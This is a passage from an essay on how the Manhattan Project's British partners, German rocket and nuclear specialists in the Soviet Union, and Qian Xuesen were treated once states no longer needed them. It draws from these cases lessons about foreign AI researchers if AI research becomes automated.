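| December 1942 to mid-1943 | Little | Almost nothing |
| August 1943 to 1945 | Physicists and other specialists | Bomb research, but little about plutonium plants |
| Early 1946 to 1947 | Little, except continued cooperation on ore | Almost nothing |
| From January 1948 | More of the uranium ore | Information in nine areas |
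| From 1958 | A stronger nuclear ally against the Soviet Union | Weapon designs and nuclear materials |

This pattern is the best historical support for the claim that a state's restraint depends on its needs. But Britain's leverage over the United States in 1948 came from uranium ore, which a government can withhold. British scientists had already given the Americans most of what they knew, so Britain could no longer withhold that knowledge.

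Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, and the two governments signed a new agreement that July. Britain's hydrogen bomb was only one reason for the change. In October 1957 the Soviet Union alarmed Americans by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, and President Eisenhower promised later that month to seek the amendment, two weeks before the British hydrogen bomb test. Still, the new law made a country's own success a condition of American help, so Britain regained access partly by showing that it could manage without that help.

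### Spies, and a Congress that didn't know

Winston Churchill blamed the McMahon Act on Congress's ignorance of the Quebec Agreement. In April 1954, he told Parliament that he had shown Senator Brien McMahon the agreement two years earlier, and that McMahon had replied that there would have been no Act if Congress had seen it (Hansard, 1954). McMahon, who had since died, had also said in public that the senators who wrote the law didn't know about the wartime agreements and might now reconsider.

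Churchill had reasons to press this version of events, since he was blaming Attlee for failing to protect the agreement and hoped to persuade Congress to relax the Act, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*. Truman's refusal also weakens Churchill's explanation, because Truman knew about the Quebec Agreement and turned Attlee down more than three months before the Act became law. It is also unclear whether Congress would have been more generous if it had known about the agreement. Senior members were horrified when they learned that it had given Britain a veto over the use of the bomb.

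Spying probably made the Act stricter. In March 1946, while senators were working on the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the project in Canada. The senators tightened the bill's secrecy rules that spring. Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the wartime atomic spies, confessed in 1950, four years after the Act passed, and his case made the law harder to relax. Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. As Wellerstein points out, Conant had wanted to exclude the British to protect secrecy, and Fuchs proved him right about the danger. But Fuchs also made major contributions to the bomb.

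American officials seem to have stopped cooperating with Britain in the winter of 1945–46 mainly because they no longer needed its help. Spies and an uninformed Congress help explain why the break became so complete and lasted so long. American officials had other worries, including the United Nations talks on controlling atomic weapons and putting plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

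The Act shut out Britain but did not force immigrants to leave. Bethe was born in Germany and Edward Teller, another leading physicist at Los Alamos, in Hungary. Both had become American citizens in 1941, and both continued to advise on or work on American weapons after the war. Carson Mark, a Canadian government employee, stayed at Los Alamos after the British left. He ran the theoretical division from 1947 to 1973 and became an American citizen in the 1950s. The British case is therefore better evidence of how a state treats other countries than of how it treats foreign researchers who settle there.

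### German specialists in the Soviet Union

In July 1945 Soviet engineers set up an institute at Bleicherode, in occupied Germany, to reconstruct the flight controls of the V-2, a German missile far ahead of anything the Allies had. The institute began with 12 Germans and grew quickly. The Soviet Union could offer them food, pay and a chance to keep working in their own country, but that chance lasted little more than a year. In the early hours of October 22, 1946, Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,500 German specialists from many industries and took them to the Soviet Union by train, along with about 4,000 family members.

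The rocket specialists passed on their knowledge mainly by working beside Soviet engineers. The two groups reconstructed drawings, assembled missiles from captured parts and tested them. In autumn 1947 the Soviet Union launched 11 V-2s from a range in southern Russia, and Germans helped find the fault that had sent early ones off course. Soviet engineers then built their own copy, the R-1, which first flew successfully in October 1948. They had taken about three years to learn to make the V-2 themselves.

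After 1947 the Soviet Union made little use of the Germans. It moved the rocket specialists to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake between Moscow and Leningrad, and gave them design problems, such as how to build a missile with a much longer range. Soviet engineers read their reports and questioned them about their ideas, but told them very little about the missiles being developed elsewhere. The Soviet Union built none of the missiles the Germans designed there, though its engineers could borrow ideas from the reports.

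Most of the rocket specialists went home between late 1951 and late 1953. Soviet officials first kept them away from secret work for a time so that their knowledge would go out of date. German nuclear specialists had contributed more to their programme, and several received Soviet state prizes for it, but their usefulness kept many of them in captivity until 1955 or later.

The argument about restraint would lead us to expect almost the reverse of how the Soviet Union treated its German scientists. It took them from their homes in 1946, when it needed them most, and released them once it no longer needed them. It could do without their goodwill because they couldn't leave. An American lab has no such power over Meera, who could resign and move to Toronto. The German case also can't show that the scientists were isolated because they were no longer needed. Soviet leaders had good reason to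 keep recent enemies away from new missiles, and they wanted an industry of their own from the start.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian came to the United States from China in 1935 and earned a master's degree at MIT and a doctorate at Caltech. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which later became one of NASA's main research centres. During the Second World War he had clearance for secret military research, although he was a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

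In June 1950 the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's clearance. The FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Communists had taken power in China the year before, and the Korean War began that June. Without clearance he couldn't continue much of his research, so he decided to go back to China. Officials seized his luggage, detained him for about two weeks and began proceedings to deport him. But they kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge of American rockets would go out of date. In 1955 the United States let him leave during negotiations in which China released captured American airmen.

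Nobody had promised Qian anything like the Hyde Park agreement. He hadn't yet become a citizen, and the government could withdraw his clearance at any time. His usefulness protected him, but only weakly once officials suspected him. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, reportedly called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian became the first director of China's military missile academy and a founder of its space programme. It is hard to say how much sooner China built missiles because of him. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and drawings in the late 1950s, and the first missile China built, in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet model derived from the V-2. By then, Qian's knowledge of American secrets was ten years old. He probably mattered more because he could train engineers and organise a large programme, skills that don't go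 out of date in five years.

The United States could replace Qian fairly well. By 1950 more than 100 German rocket engineers were working for the Army under Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2. Qian's case is therefore weak evidence about how a government would treat researchers it couldn't replace. It better illustrates the mistake of expelling a researcher without asking how much he would help a rival, which automation would make easier.

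### How far these cases apply to AI labs

Both the United States and the Soviet Union stopped foreign scientists from leaving after taking them off secret work. A government that had automated AI research might do the same, since a researcher it no longer needed could still tell a rival how the systems worked. China already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI specialists. Once research was automated, someone like Wei might risk losing the right to leave as well as the right to stay.

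The most important difference from AI is that the Germans were replaced by capable Soviet engineers, who learned by doing the work. Having mastered the V-2, they could go on to design the next missile. AI wouldn't require American researchers to take over, so it could end the need for foreign ones in fields where the country trains too few people. But agents that can do today's research may fail at whatever comes next. If they did, a government that had driven out its experts would need them again, as the United States needed Britain within a year of Roosevelt's decision to restrict cooperation.

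Replacement by AI could also happen faster, and the people affected could see it coming more clearly. Researchers at frontier labs are building and testing the agents that may replace them, much as the Germans at Bleicherode taught the engineers who would replace them. The researchers can therefore look for another job while they still have something to offer, which the Germans could not do after October 1946.

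State control also makes the British and German cases poor guides to private labs. Only governments bought atomic bombs and long-range missiles, so a scientist shut out by the government had nowhere else in the country to do the same work. Qian worked at a private university, but much of his research depended on military clearance. Today a researcher who loses a job at Anthropic can go to Google, and both companies can lobby or sue if the government tries to remove their staff. These protections would weaken if the government took control of frontier AI for security reasons, as it did with atomic energy in 1946.

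Three cases are also very few, and historians remember them partly because they ended in exclusion or departure. Von Braun's team is a counterexample. The United States brought his engineers over after the war despite their work for the Nazis, and he became an American citizen in April 1955, five months before Qian sailed for China. The country needed the team much less after the Moon landings, but most of them had become citizens, and they stayed. One exception was Arthur Rudolph, who left in 1984 and gave up his citizenship after investigators examined his role in using slave labour to build V-2s.
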